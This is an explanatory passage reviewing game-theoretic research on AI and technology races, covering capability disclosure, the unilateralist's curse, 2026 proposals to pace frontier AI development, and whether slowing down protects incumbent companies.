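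Knowing how capable a rival is can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states building a powerful military technology. Each state has a given capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, and more safety makes a disaster less likely if it wins. A disaster harms both states equally.

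If the states know each other's capabilities, they may find that one is far ahead. The leader can then be careful with little risk of losing its lead, and the other has little to gain by sacrificing safety. But if they find that they are close, both have a strong reason to sacrifice it.

The effect is clearest when the state with the better performance always wins. In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and enmity, which measures the harm from losing to the rival on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9. The chance of disaster is 89 percent if the leader's advantage in capability is 0.1, 50 percent if it is 0.45, and zero if it is 0.9 or more.

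If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk. A state near the bottom of the range expects to be behind and cuts safety to compensate, even if its rival is just as weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that states that don't know even their own capability never take more risk than states that know only their own.

Whether disclosure makes the race safer depends on what they call decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the main example, disclosure is safer as long as a lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65 percent chance of winning. Above that, secrecy is safer. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. This suggests openness early in a race and more caution about publishing capabilities later.

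The race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it has less reason to be cautious.

Their historical cases include the American response to Soviet missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Proof of how few missiles the Soviet Union had might have prevented much of this buildup.

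Once the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, it sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden, and its rivals did not race to match it.

These cases show that both effects can occur, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it. The missile race, for example, involved deliberate exaggeration as well as secrecy.

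Their warning applies to information about how close rivals are, while *Racing to Ruin* deals with information about whether a rival has stopped. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed pace without telling competitors how capable its models were. This would be harder if the agreed pace were defined as a level of capability, because confirming compliance would reveal roughly how capable the models were.

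### When the most optimistic developer decides

Well-meaning developers can release a model too early even if none of them wants to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when several people want what is best for everyone and each can act alone on personal judgment, somebody will act more often than is best, because it takes only one person who underestimates the harm. Suppose 20 developers could each publish a model that does more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it badly enough to do so. The chance that at least one publishes is 88 percent, and the most optimistic developer determines the release date. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated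 the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support such a principle, which it notes Bostrom and colleagues concede. The objection carries less weight for a release that nobody can undo, since past cases in which acting alone turned out well may not have carried a comparable risk.

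### What the proposals of 2026 would supply

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon voiced support.

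Embedding evaluators in AI companies is the proposal that most directly improves detection. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. An evaluator who follows a company's internal research could shorten or eliminate the delay before rivals learn of a secret race. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

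This helps with pacing only if the evaluators measure how fast a company is developing and tell its rivals in time. An evaluator who checks a finished model for dangerous abilities and reports privately to the company would make that model safer but would not reassure competitors. The commitments also leave out any developer that refuses to take part, and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms.

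Public endorsements can build some trust, but they are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that a company would slow down. They could still matter if racing and waiting are both equilibria, because each company then only needs to expect the others to wait. If trust is so low that racing is the only equilibrium, a joint announcement would change nothing by itself.

Safety policies that let a company relax its rules when rivals do not hold back are closer to a threat than a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, such a threat helps because firms can keep pacing when each would race if the other did. But the threat works only if each company also commits to slowing down when the others do.

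In their statement, the employees ask for verification tools, which would help with detection once they exist. Until then, the statement may build a little trust, because it suggests that many people inside rival companies share their concern.

The outside auditors in the White House accord could help with detection if they looked at the pace of development, but they would have no agreed limit to check it against. The accord is also voluntary, so it provides no enforcement.

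In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported, and the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could reduce the chance that one country mistakes an accident for an attack or a sign of a secret programme. It does not let either country inspect the other's laboratories, so it would do little to help detect a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the two countries, but an agreement between American companies could not make Chinese developers hold back.

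None of these measures requires a company to slow down or penalises one that does not. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms need no outside enforcement if the danger is great enough and they can observe and trust each other, because a firm that breaks away starts a race it would rather avoid.

But the firms in these models count only their own lost profits. The risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the firms in business would give them much less reason to wait. If the hazard rate that matters to them is below the first limit, no amount of monitoring will sustain pacing. Governments would then have to impose a limit or change the firms' incentives, for example through the liability or profit-sharing that Tan proposes.

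### Whether slowing down protects incumbents

Critics argue that intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for this objection. A leading company has an interest in a rule that lets it keep its position while spending less on the race.

Fudenberg and Koh's results give the objection some support. Whenever both racing and pacing are equilibria and the hazard rate is above the first limit, the two firms earn more by pacing. Their models leave out customers, who would wait longer for better products, and new companies that might want to enter. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can resemble a cartel, whatever its purpose.

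What is good for the firms is also not always safe. The second paper finds that when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, some equilibria pay both firms more than pacing does. In these equilibria, the firms take turns developing beyond the level that safety research can handle, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will follow.

The strength of the objection depends on which developers a rule restrains. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader is the one that loses by waiting. A limit that applied only at the frontier would work in much the same way and could narrow the gap between companies. A rule that slowed every developer equally would preserve the leaders' advantage, and so would safety requirements that only large companies could afford. But even a limit at the frontier would prevent newcomers from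 overtaking the leaders, and overtaking is one of the main ways competition normally displaces them.
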